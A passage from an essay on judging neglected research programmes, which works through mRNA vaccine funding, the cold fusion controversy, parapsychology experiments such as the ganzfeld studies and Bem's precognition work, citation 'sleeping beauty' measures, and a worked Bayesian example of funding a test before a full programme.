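Marty Makary, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a more reasonable argument in February 2026. He said in BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) that he believed in the technology, but that companies had earned more than $50 billion from mRNA vaccines and could pay for their own research. The principle that public money should go to work nobody else would fund is sound, but it works here only if companies are willing to invest. Moderna's chief executive had said in January that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among US officials. Weissman told Undark that private money had replaced very little of the lost funding. An international partnership gave Moderna $54 million, about 7% of the value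 of the contract it had lost.

In February that year, the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for its mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed itself a week later. In June, the agency's scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data, as Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*. Specific criticisms like these are much more useful for judging the vaccine than a cancelled contract, because other experts can examine them. An advisory panel then supported the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. The FDA had cleared it by mid-August, although Pecci (2026) warned in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that public scepticism about mRNA could still limit its use.

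## Checking whether a claimed effect survives better experiments: cold fusion

Karikó and Weissman's discovery became more convincing as the tests got harder, moving from cells to mice and then to people. Cold fusion researchers have also complained that journals and funders ignored them, but after 37 years they still have no widely accepted experiment that other laboratories can repeat on demand.

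On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Fleischmann was one of the most distinguished electrochemists of his day. The two men feared that Steven Jones of nearby Brigham Young University would announce similar work first, according to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a sympathetic history written partly by researchers in the field.

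Fleischmann and Pons passed an electric current between a platinum electrode and a palladium one in heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. The current splits the water, and the palladium absorbs the deuterium. They claimed that the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. Nuclei repel each other so strongly that fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees.

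### Measuring the heat

The claim depended on calorimetry, the measurement of heat. The electrical power entering a cell is the voltage V times the current I. Some of it splits the water and leaves with the escaping gases. For heavy water this takes about 1.54 volts, so

expected heat = (V − 1.54) × I.

Any heat above the expected amount is "excess heat". At 5 volts and 1 amp, 5 watts go in, 1.54 watts leave with the gases and the cell should give off 3.46 watts. A reading of 3.70 watts would be an excess of 0.24 watts, or about 7%. But if 16% of the gas recombined into water inside the cell, the reaction would release about 0.25 watts, enough to account for the whole excess. One remedy is to seal the cell and recombine all the gas, so that the expected heat is V × I.

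Nathan Lewis, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), raised other objections. Hot spots in the liquid could cause misleading thermometer readings. A cell might also store chemical energy slowly and release it in a burst, which would look like excess power even if total energy balanced over the whole experiment.

### The missing neutrons

Physicists already knew what happens when two deuterium nuclei fuse. The energies below, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), come from *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), a presentation by ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research.

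| Products | Energy released | Share of ordinary fusions |
|---|---|---|
| Helium-3 and a neutron | 3.27 MeV | About half |
| Tritium and a proton | 4.03 MeV | About half |
| Helium-4 and a gamma ray | 23.9 MeV | About 1 in 10 million |

The average fusion therefore releases about 3.65 MeV, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule a second, so producing it takes

1 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second.

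About half of deuterium fusions emit a neutron, so a cell producing one watt from fusion would emit roughly 850 billion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre from it without shielding would receive a fatal dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health and reported only small numbers of neutrons. Even Messinger and colleagues concede that Fleischmann and Pons blundered in the gamma-ray measurements they offered as evidence.

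This calculation rules out ordinary fusion as the source of the heat. Supporters replied that nearly every fusion in palladium makes helium-4 and passes its energy to the metal as heat, without a gamma ray. For that to be true, helium-4, which normally forms once in 10 million fusions, would have to become the usual product, and the gamma ray that normally accompanies it would have to disappear. Physicists have found the ordinary proportions of fusion products at every energy they have measured.

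Helium is also hard to use as evidence. At 23.8 MeV per fusion, generating one watt would produce about 2.6 × 10¹¹ helium atoms a second. After a day that is less than a millionth of a litre, about as much helium as in a sixth of a litre of air, so a small leak could produce the same reading.

### The failures of 1989

Many laboratories tried the experiment within weeks, and most found nothing. On 1 May Lewis and his Caltech colleague Steven Koonin attacked the claim at a physics meeting in Baltimore, and many physicists regarded the matter as closed. *Nature* later published several negative studies. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) quotes the science writer Philip Ball as saying that one of these teams used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment.

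Messinger and colleagues argue that most of these attempts were not replications. Fleischmann and Pons had not published how they prepared the palladium or loaded it with deuterium, so others had to guess. The two men also reportedly said that only 10–20% of their palladium electrodes gave excess heat, yet a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested just one.

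The second objection is a good one. If 15% of electrodes work, a laboratory that tests one will see nothing 85% of the time. It would need to test 19 for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once, since 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 5%. A single failure was therefore weak evidence against the effect, though dozens of failures in different laboratories were much stronger evidence. The missing instructions excuse the people who failed to repeat the experiment, but omitting them does not count in favour of the people who first reported it.

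A panel appointed by the US Department of Energy reported in November 1989. It found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would become a useful source of energy, and noted that fusion of this kind would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It opposed any special programme or research centre. But it was more generous than the field's reputation suggests, and supported modest funding for careful experiments, preferably with sealed cells and with laboratories exchanging materials.

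### Fifteen years of better instruments

By 1993 supporters had a promising explanation for the erratic results. American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat never appeared when the palladium held fewer than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and nearly always appeared above that. This was progress by Lakatos's standard, because it gave other laboratories a ratio to aim for and a result to expect.

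The search for neutrons was less encouraging. An Italian group led by Francesco Scaramuzzi bought one of the world's best detection systems and installed it under the Gran Sasso mountain, where rock blocks nearly all the background neutrons caused by cosmic rays. The group still got positive results only occasionally and had no procedure for producing them.

Better instruments help distinguish real effects from errors. Suppose a cell produces 0.2 watts of extra heat. A calorimeter with an error of 0.2 watts can barely detect it, but one with an error of 0.01 watts will show it clearly. If the 0.2 watts instead came from a flaw in the first calorimeter, the second will show much less extra heat or none. The antibiotic treatment for ulcers passed a test of this kind, since its advantage was larger in the Austrian trial than in the less conclusive Perth trial.

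In 2004 the Department of Energy looked at cold fusion again, at the request of researchers in the field. They chose the evidence themselves and sent it to 18 reviewers, nine of whom also heard a day of presentations. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises their opinions:

- On excess heat, they split about evenly. Some found the evidence compelling. Others objected that the excess was only a few per cent of the power supplied, so calibration errors could explain it.
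- On nuclear reactions, two-thirds of those who commented found the evidence inconclusive. One was convinced and the rest were somewhat convinced.
- On helium, they learned that researchers had detected it in five of 16 cells that seemed to produce excess heat, usually at levels very close to the background.

Most reviewers on both sides agreed that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade, even though calorimeters had become much more sophisticated. This is the most damaging finding in the review, because even reviewers who believed in the heat accepted it. If excess heat appeared nearly every time a threshold was reached, researchers should have had a repeatable experiment within eleven years.

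Nearly all the reviewers thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, though none wanted a dedicated programme. Several added that more experiments like those of the previous fifteen years were unlikely to help. Some researchers complain that agencies never funded individual proposals.

### Google and ARPA-E

Google began funding a new search for cold fusion in 2015. It spent about $10 million on roughly a dozen projects involving some 30 researchers, at universities including MIT and the University of British Columbia. The researchers built calorimeters that work reliably under extreme conditions and developed better ways to load metals with hydrogen. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect.

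However, the team could not reach the conditions that supporters consider most favourable. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the work at UBC, explained in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that heavily loaded palladium is unstable and hard to keep steady long enough to measure. This makes the negative result weaker evidence against cold fusion. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a backer starts with a 5% chance that cold fusion is real. If the programme had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, finding nothing lowers the figure to about 2.6%. If it had only a 20% chance, the figure falls to about 4%. The case for cold fusion is also somewhat weaker because a well-equipped team could not create the required conditions in several years.

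In February 2023 ARPA-E announced eight more projects, intended to "break the stalemate", as Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported. "Low-energy nuclear reactions" is the name that many researchers now prefer. The budgets in ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) add up to $9.96 million:

| Team | Budget | Work |
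|---|---|---|
| MIT | $2.00 million | Stimulate gas-loaded metals with lasers and look for neutrons and unusual isotopes |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | $1.50 million | Look for reactions at energies below 500 electronvolts while varying the materials |
| Stanford University | $1.50 million | Expose metal nanoparticles to deuterium gas and look for nuclear products |
| Energetics Technology Center | $1.50 million | Run electrolysis with a particle detector very close to the electrode |
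| Texas Tech University | $1.15 million | Make and analyse materials, and detect nuclear products for other teams |
| University of Michigan | $1.11 million | Test claims of excess heat with a calorimeter that can resolve millionths of a watt |
| University of Michigan | $0.90 million | Measure neutrons, gamma rays and ions |
| Amphionic | $0.30 million | Vary the size and spacing of palladium particles in electrodes |

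Most of the teams are looking for nuclear products, which is sensible because these are much easier to detect than heat. Michigan's calorimeter can barely detect a millionth of a watt, but ordinary fusion at that power would emit about 850,000 neutrons a second. This calculation doesn't apply if cold fusion makes only helium.

ARPA-E's call for proposals limited each project to 30 months, so most of the work should be finished. No overall verdict seems to have appeared by October 2026, and until one does, the programme is not evidence for either side.

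### The experiment of 2025

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group published another paper in *Nature*, this time reporting fusion. Its bench-top machine, the Thunderbird Reactor, fires deuterium ions at a palladium target inside a vacuum chamber. According to Chemistry World, the target is also an electrode in an electrochemical cell, which loads it with deuterium from heavy water. UBC Chemistry reports that one volt packs in as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure normally would. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%.

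This is a useful result about metals and fusion, but it does not support the 1989 claim. The beam's ions arrive with high energy, which lets some of them overcome the repulsion between nuclei. Fleischmann and Pons had no such beam. In the new experiment, electrochemistry only adds more deuterium for the beam to hit.

The power is also far too small. Nature Asia reports an output of about a billionth of a watt for every 15 watts supplied. Even Michigan's calorimeter would be about a thousand times too coarse to detect it. At the usual rate of neutron production, a billionth of a watt corresponds to roughly 850 neutrons a second, so physicists can study the reaction by counting neutrons instead of measuring heat.

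Ball nevertheless wrote in The New World that the team had been "vindicated" in its view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was not real. Berkeley Lab (2026) is offering to license a related method, in which alpha particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in loaded metals. This method also needs energetic particles from outside, and it emits the usual neutrons and protons.

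### The reputation trap

Huw Price, a philosopher of science and co-author of *Gatekeeping*, thinks cold fusion is in a "reputation trap". Scientists regard cold fusion as discredited because experiments failed in 1989, so they dismiss new positive results, and anyone who examines those results with an open mind risks being discredited too. Price considers this especially reckless when a wrong dismissal could deprive the world of a clean source of energy. He suggests that even a 5% chance that cold fusion works would justify serious attention.

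There is good evidence of this stigma. In March 1990 an editor at *Nature* wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, resigned from the American Physical Society because its journal's reviewers had treated his paper on the subject with contempt. A US Navy scientist recalled that people had considered such work "a career ender".

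But people kept studying cold fusion despite the stigma. Physics Today estimated in 2004 that perhaps several hundred people were working on it worldwide. Besides the money from Google and ARPA-E, philanthropists gave the University of Missouri $5.5 million for a laboratory in 2012, the European Union awarded two grants totalling €9.7 million, and Tokyo's government gave the company Clean Planet about $6.8 million in 2025. These five sources add up to more than $40 million, not counting private investors or military laboratories. Cold fusion is still neglected compared with conventional fusion, which has received about $25 billion for just one international reactor, but cold fusion experiments fit on a bench. Google alone spent about as much on cold fusion as CIFAR's programme on neural networks reportedly cost over ten years.

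Price would dispute that the effect has failed to grow. He cites Brillouin Energy, a Californian company. A tester at the research institute SRI International reported that the company's excess heat rose from a few thousandths of a watt in 2016 to several watts in 2018, and the company later claimed about 50 watts. In 2022 Price gave at least 80% odds that Clean Planet's devices produced heat that chemistry could not explain, partly because the company reported a 100-watt model in 2018 and tests of one-kilowatt prototypes in 2021.

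These figures come mainly from companies that hope to sell the devices, and the programmes that published their methods and had nothing to sell have not confirmed them. In 2015, for example, Price was encouraged by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a one-megawatt reactor. But Rossi's financial backer later refused to pay him, and by 2019 Price acknowledged evidence of dishonesty. Clean Planet and a boiler manufacturer planned to start selling boilers in 2023. Messinger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Clean Planet appeared to be doing very well, but their evidence was its partners, investors and grant.

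Price's argument about stakes is a version of the formula p > C/V. Because success would be worth trillions of dollars, almost any claim about free energy meets this condition, including Rossi's. The argument is much stronger for cheap, decisive tests than for an open-ended programme.

### What a backer could have known in 1990

Several warning signs were visible within a year. Fusion that produced the claimed heat would also have produced neutrons, but they were not there. Fleischmann and Pons had announced their result before publishing a usable method, and *Nature*'s editor complained in April 1989 that they had not reported basic control experiments, such as running the same cell with ordinary water. Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the first government panel, insisted on adding a preamble to its report. The preamble warned that supporters could dismiss any good experiment that found nothing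 by saying that cold fusion had not worked that day for unknown reasons.

None of these signs proved that the heat was an error. Ramsey also wrote that even one short but valid period of cold fusion would be revolutionary. A few well-controlled experiments were worth paying for in 1990, and the panel had said so.

Other signs took longer to appear. In 1994 the Caltech physicist David Goodstein observed that cold fusion researchers felt besieged and rarely criticised one another's work, for fear of helping their opponents. Reviewers could not see until 2004 that the effect had stayed small while calorimeters improved. From then on, a backer had good reason to refuse more experiments of the same kind and to consider only experiments that would resolve a specific doubt.

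In 2016 the SRI tester described Brillouin's reactor as transportable and reproducible, and said its reaction could be started and stopped at will. A simple test would therefore be to run the reactor beside an identical device that should produce no extra heat. A backer could offer to pay several laboratories with no stake in the company to each run this comparison.

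## Checking a small statistical effect: parapsychology

Parapsychologists usually claim that people guess hidden or future things slightly more often than chance predicts. A single guess can't show this, so the case depends on adding up hundreds or thousands of guesses without bias. Cold fusion researchers, by contrast, claim to have measured heat, which a better calorimeter can confirm or rule out.

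Psi is parapsychologists' term for telepathy, clairvoyance (perceiving hidden objects), precognition (perceiving future events) and moving objects by thought. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, a paper by psi researchers, dates the field to the late 1800s. For much of the twentieth century, experimenters asked people to guess card symbols, coloured lights or the faces of a die. In *Feeling the Future* (2011), Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, cites a review of 309 such precognition experiments from 1935 to 1977. The review found a small but consistent excess of correct guesses.

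The field is still small. A recent survey of its best-known method covered 47 years of experiments, run by only 46 principal investigators. Some parapsychologists work at universities, including Padua and Adelaide, and others at specialised centres such as the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California. Without reliable totals for funding and posts, it is hard to say how neglected they are compared with other psychologists. But leading psychology journals have published their results several times.

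### The ganzfeld experiment

The best-known method is the ganzfeld, German for "whole field". *Stage 2 Registered Report* (Tressoldi and Storm, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A receiver reclines under red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and hears steady noise through headphones. In another room, a sender looks at a randomly chosen picture or video clip, the target. The receiver describes whatever comes to mind for 15 to 30 minutes, then tries to pick the target from a set that usually includes three decoys. The assistant with the receiver must not know which one is the target.

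With four choices, pure guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A famous series of these experiments had a hit rate of about 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rate, while limiting false alarms to 5%, a study needs about

[1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.32 × 0.68)]² ÷ (0.32 − 0.25)² ≈ 250 trials.

The average ganzfeld study has had 43 trials. A study of that size would detect a true 32% hit rate only about three times in ten, so one failed study is weak evidence against the effect. Parapsychologists therefore rely on meta-analyses, which combine many studies.

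### Meta-analyses that disagree

In 1985 the parapsychologist Charles Honorton combined 28 ganzfeld studies and found a hit rate of 38%. The psychologist Ray Hyman criticised his methods, and the two then agreed on stricter rules for future experiments. Honorton's laboratory followed them, using a computer to choose the targets and record the answers. *Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) reported a hit rate of 32.2% in the new experiments and argued that ganzfeld results now deserved psychologists' attention.

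Hyman (1994), in *Anomaly or Artifact?*, agreed that the methods had improved but objected that the tests of randomisation were inadequate. This objection is serious because if the computer chose appealing pictures too often, receivers could beat 25% by picking whichever picture they liked best.

Milton and Wiseman (1999), in *Does Psi Exist?*, then combined 30 newer studies from seven laboratories and found an average effect size of only 0.013, compared with about 0.16 for a 32% hit rate. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high 24% of the time. But the statistician Jessica Utts later pooled the individual trials from these studies and counted 327 hits in 1,198, or 27.3%. Chance would produce a hit rate at least that high only 3.6% of the time. The results differ because Utts gave each trial equal weight, while Milton and Wiseman had given each study equal weight, so anyone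 who chooses the method after seeing the results can reach either conclusion.

The result also depends on which studies are included. *Updating the Ganzfeld Database* (Bem, Palmer and Broughton, 2001) added ten newer studies to Milton and Wiseman's thirty, and the effect became significant again.

Tressoldi and Storm tried to limit such choices by having reviewers approve their plan in advance. They combined 113 results from 1974 to 2020 and found an average effect of about 0.08, with no sign of decline. The effect was larger for participants selected for traits thought to favour psi.

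Their paper also contains reasons for doubt. The median effect was only 0.017, so a minority of studies produced most of the average. The median study had about a 9% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, yet they report significant results in 22.5% of studies. Real differences between studies could explain the surplus, but so could unreported failures.

Their recommended sample sizes also look too small. They advise at least 245 trials, which is enough to detect a 32% hit rate, but an effect of 0.08 means a rate of about 28.5%. By the formula above, detecting that takes nearly 1,000 trials. For selected participants in telepathy experiments, where they found an effect of 0.14, they suggest that 50 trials are enough, but the formula gives about 330.

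### How to get an effect from nothing

Optional stopping means letting the results decide when to end an experiment. Suppose people guess the tosses of a fair coin, and each person stops after a hit but gets a second try after a miss. Half of them score 100%, a quarter score 50% and a quarter score 0%, so the average score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 0% = 62.5%.

In this example nobody has any ability, so half of all the guesses are still wrong, and pooling them removes the bias. Pooling doesn't help when researchers instead use the significance test to decide when to stop. If they test after 50 participants, stop if the result is significant and otherwise test again after 100, their risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 8%, and additional tests raise it further.

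Selective reporting can have a larger effect. Suppose many laboratories each run 40 ganzfeld trials and telepathy does not exist. By luck, about half of them will score above 25%, with an average of roughly 30.5%, and the rest will average about 19.5%. If all the lucky studies appear in print but only a quarter of the unlucky ones do, the published hit rate is

(4 × 30.5% + 1 × 19.5%) ÷ 5 ≈ 28.3%.

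This is almost exactly the effect that Tressoldi and Storm found. They calculated that publication bias could explain it away only if significant positive results were at least four times as likely to be published as other results, and they considered this reassuring. Parapsychology journals do publish negative results as a matter of policy, which makes such a strong bias less likely. But that policy has no effect on experiments that researchers abandoned after a bad start and never wrote up.

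### Bem's nine experiments

Bem's 2011 paper reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight gave significant results. He reversed the time order of familiar psychological effects. In two of the experiments, for example, people recalled words better if they would practise them only after the memory test.

In Experiment 1, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. Students found the erotic pictures 53.1% of the time and the others 49.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance. The whole finding is 48 more correct guesses than expected from chance, out of 1,560 guesses on erotic trials.

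Bem was fairly open about his extensive pilot testing, several personality measures that predicted nothing and a small extra experiment that found no effect. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) accuses him of obtaining his results through questionable research practices. Outsiders can't easily establish what happened during the pilot testing, but they could repeat the experiments, and Bem offered them the software.

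*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) repeated one of Bem's memory experiments three times, with 150 participants in all, and found no effect. FORRT's *Feeling the future* lists eight replications of Bem's paper, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues replied with *Feeling the future* (2016), which combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. An early version reported that chance would produce such a strong result about once in eight billion times. But it counted experiments from before 2011 as replications of Bem's. Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex post *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), found only seven experiments that were both peer-reviewed and close copies of Bem's. Three had positive effects, two had negative ones and two were near zero.

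Andrew Gelman's blog (2014) explains how an honest analyst can still reach such extreme odds. Each reasonable choice about which studies to include or how to analyse them can strengthen the result a little, and these gains multiply. If each choice makes the evidence look twice as strong, thirty choices make it look about a billion times stronger.

### The Transparent Psi Project

Supporters and critics could have argued about the old studies indefinitely. Instead, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, organised a new test of Experiment 1, called the Transparent Psi Project, with safeguards that both sides accepted in advance:

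- A panel of 15 supporters and 14 critics, including Bem, agreed on the design. It also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome.
- One central server ran the experiment for every laboratory.
- The data went straight to a public archive that keeps every version, so nobody could delete or alter results unnoticed.
- Experimenters filmed a practice session, which the project's leaders and outside auditors checked.
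- The team could stop only at planned points, and only if four different statistical tests agreed.

Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses on erotic trials. They guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, which is about 40 fewer hits than expected by chance. Bem's hit rate would have produced about 1,160 more hits than expected by chance.

The project had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true rate of 51%. It would probably have missed a rate of 50.2%, so its result is compatible with a minute effect, but not with anything like the one Bem reported. Most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, and some parapsychologists think that experimenters' scepticism suppresses psi. Kekecs and colleagues found no relation between the experimenters' beliefs and the participants' scores.

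Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, repeated the test three more times with a total of 26,483 participants. The first study found no precognition, but the hit rate was slightly below chance, at 49.48%. They predicted that the second study would also come out below chance, and it did, with a significant result of 49.65% over 127,000 trials. In the third study, with 217,800 trials, the hit rate was 50.07% and the effect had disappeared. If they had stopped after the second study, parapsychology would have had a preregistered, confirmed anomaly.

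### Is a low prior a fair reason to refuse?

Many scientists reject psi because it seems to conflict with physics. In a 1979 survey that Bem cites, 34% of American psychology professors called psi impossible, compared with 2% of professors in other subjects. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* notes that many psychologists believe precognition cannot exist.

Bem argued that the lack of a theory justifies asking for stronger evidence, but not rejecting all evidence in advance, because discoveries often come before their explanations. The history of continental drift supports his argument, since Wegener couldn't convincingly explain what moved the continents. Tressoldi and Storm suggest that psi would be normal if the mind does not depend on the brain, and cite a 2018 review by Etzel Cardeña for possible theories. No experiment can test their suggestion, because it doesn't predict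 how often a receiver should succeed.

One group of critics set their prior, the odds they gave before seeing the evidence, at 10²⁰ to 1 against psi. Bem and his colleagues replied that their 90 experiments should shorten those odds by a factor of about a billion. Alexander thinks both sides were wrong. In his view, nobody should be as certain as the critics claimed to be, and Bem's factor compares psi only with chance, when a flaw shared by the experiments is a more likely alternative.

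Suppose a reader gives psi a one-in-a-million chance of being real, and a one-in-ten chance that experiments of this kind share a flaw that produces positive results (both figures are invented). If psi and the flaw explain the data equally well and luck does not, the chance that psi is real becomes

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.1) ≈ 1 in 100,000.

More experiments of the same kind won't raise this figure, but better safeguards could. If the Transparent Psi Project's precautions had cut the chance of a flaw to 1 in 10,000, a clearly positive result would have raised the chance that psi is real to about 1%.

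A low prior is therefore a fair reason to refuse money for another ordinary experiment, but not to refuse every possible test. The critics on the project's panel were still open to a test, and they agreed beforehand on what a positive result would look like.

### The scoring sheet

The same four entries used for neural networks give the following picture at the end of 2025:

| Entry | Parapsychology |
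|---|---|
| Predictions made in advance | Receivers will pick the right target more than 25% of the time. People will find future erotic pictures more than 50% of the time. |
| Predictions confirmed | None that independent laboratories can repeat reliably. One below-chance result held up once and then disappeared. |
| Repairs made only after failures | Sceptical experimenters suppress psi. Gifted people score above chance and others below it, so the average looks like chance. The Transparent Psi Project found no support for either. |
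| Problems solved that outsiders cared about | Better research methods. In the 1970s a parapsychology journal tried an early form of registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the results exist. |

Parapsychology is a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense, partly because its central claim rules out so few results. The Skeptic's Dictionary points out that ganzfeld researchers took any significant departure from chance as evidence of psi. If scores above chance show psi and scores below it show "negative psi", a researcher has two ways to succeed by luck.

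The last row is a real achievement whether or not psi is real. Stuart Ritchie, one of the psychologists who failed to replicate Bem's memory experiment, was so impressed by the newer research that he wrote that parapsychology had gone from "a jester" to "a knight in shining armour" (*Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two*).

A backer could still justify one more test, because Tressoldi and Storm's claim about selected participants in telepathy experiments is specific. About 330 trials with the Transparent Psi Project's safeguards would be a reasonable check of it. Another meta-analysis of the old studies would not be worth funding.

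### A control group for science

In a drug trial, the control group takes a dummy pill, and its recovery rate shows how many patients would have got better anyway. Allan Crossman suggested in *Parapsychology* that parapsychologists could serve as a control group for science itself. If psi does not exist, their rate of positive results shows how often competent researchers using ordinary scientific methods get positive results when there is nothing to find.

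Alexander developed the idea after reading Bem's meta-analysis. He listed ten standards that reformers wanted scientists to meet, such as large samples, repeated experiments and a search for unpublished work. By his count, Bem met eight of them, missing only preregistration and a large effect. Most of the ten protect against mistaking luck for a real effect, but they do little about a flaw in the experiment, because repeated experiments can all share the same flaw.

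Alexander's favourite example is an experiment on whether people can sense someone staring at them over a video link. Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in psi, and Richard Wiseman, who doesn't, ran it together in the same laboratory with the same equipment. Only Schlitz found an effect. According to Bem, this happened in two of their three joint experiments, and nobody has explained it. Alexander sees a similar pattern in research on psychotherapy, where the treatment the researchers favour tends to come out best.

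The control-group argument is partly circular, because it assumes that psi does not exist when the positive results are supposed to be evidence that it does. Before 2023 a parapsychologist could fairly have objected, but the large replications have since given an independent reason to think that at least Bem's best-known effect never existed. Parapsychologists may also be more or less careful than other researchers, so their success rate is only a rough guide to the rate of false findings elsewhere.

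Even so, the comparison is useful for judging any programme whose case rests on small effects and significance tests. Parapsychology has decades of significant results, favourable meta-analyses and papers in good journals, so these alone should not persuade a backer. An effect that sceptics also find, under a plan both sides had signed in advance, would be stronger evidence. The bacterial theory of ulcers had similar support early on, when researchers who set out to refute Marshall confirmed his claims.

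## Estimating the odds and deciding how much to fund

A positive result from a neglected programme is hard to interpret without knowing how often such programmes are right. An estimate of the programme's odds should start from this base rate, but nobody has measured it.

Measuring the share of neglected programmes that were later vindicated would require a list of every such programme in some field and period, with a verdict on each. Many of them left few records, because researchers who give up often publish nothing and funders keep rejected applications confidential. People would also disagree about what counts as one programme and when to judge it. A survey would have listed Prout's hypothesis as a failure in 1909 and as a partial success twenty years later.

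### Papers that wake up late

Papers are easier to count than programmes. People who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if hardly anyone cites it for years and then many people do. Such papers are rare by most definitions. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites a count by Glänzel and Garfield, who found that 1.3 in every 10,000 papers were neglected at first and highly cited later.

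Other counts cover only papers that had already been ignored. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or about 1 in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. For medical papers with few or no citations in the first five years, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of a later awakening at about 1 in 1,000. The two counts cover different fields, but much of the gap could come from their different definitions of sleeping and waking.

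Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, tried to avoid such definitions by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient. It compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication and m is the peak year, the line is

L(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t ÷ m.

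The coefficient B adds up the yearly shortfalls below this line, after dividing each by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

B = sum of [L(t) − c(t)] ÷ max(1, c(t)), for t = 0 to m.

Suppose a paper gets one citation a year in years 0 to 9 and then 21 in year 10. The line is L(t) = 1 + 2t, so the shortfall is 2t in each of the first ten years and zero in the last. The coefficient is

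B = 2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 90.

If the paper had received five citations a year before the same peak, B would be only 14.4, because early citations lower the score. A paper whose yearly citations rise in a straight line scores 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found a continuous range of scores, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The number of sleeping beauties therefore depends on the cut-off. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional, which is consistent with the low counts above because extreme cases are still rare. *Delayed Recognition* notes that the formula has no adjustable settings but leaves the cut-off to the user.

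Their sample also leaves out the most neglected work, because they analysed only papers with at least one citation. That excluded more than a third of the database's roughly 35 million papers.

### Why late citation is not vindication

A paper can get a high score without many citations. The invented paper above has only 31 by its peak year, but a coefficient of 90 would put it in the top 1% of the papers that Ke and colleagues scored.

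People may cite an old paper without having changed their minds about it. In 1977 Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a small social group. About thirty years later his paper became popular because researchers were using his data to test computer methods for finding communities in networks. Those citations show that the data were useful, but they are not evidence that sociologists had come to accept a theory they once rejected.

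Many sleeping beauties seem to be of this kind. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Karl Pearson, an influential statistician, published one of the top papers in 1901, and its citations took off in 2002. The paper that introduced a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo also scores highly. Statisticians had been slow to adopt that method, though they didn't think it was wrong.

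The measure can also miss vindications. Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper on ulcers would probably not score highly because researchers took it up quickly, even though many gastroenterologists had dismissed the theory. A research programme may also produce hundreds of papers, most of which are forgotten even if the programme succeeds.

These counts are evidence that ignored papers rarely become important, but 1 in 1,000 is a poor estimate of the chance that a neglected programme is sound. Writing one more paper takes little effort, whereas people who devote years to a programme have usually seen some reason to do so. A backer can instead try several base rates and see whether the decision changes.

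### Paying for a test first

Suppose 1,000 neglected programmes need money, and 20 are sound, meaning they would succeed with full funding. Each can spend one unit of money attempting a test chosen by outsiders, such as a prediction that another laboratory checks. In the time allowed, 60% of the sound programmes pass, and 5% of the unsound ones pass through luck or an unnoticed error. These figures are invented.

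Twelve sound programmes pass (60% of 20), along with 49 unsound ones (5% of 980). The chance that a programme which passes is sound is therefore

12 ÷ (12 + 49) ≈ 20%.

Passing the test raises the chance that a programme is sound from 2% to 20%, so a backer who treated a pass as proof would be wrong four times out of five.

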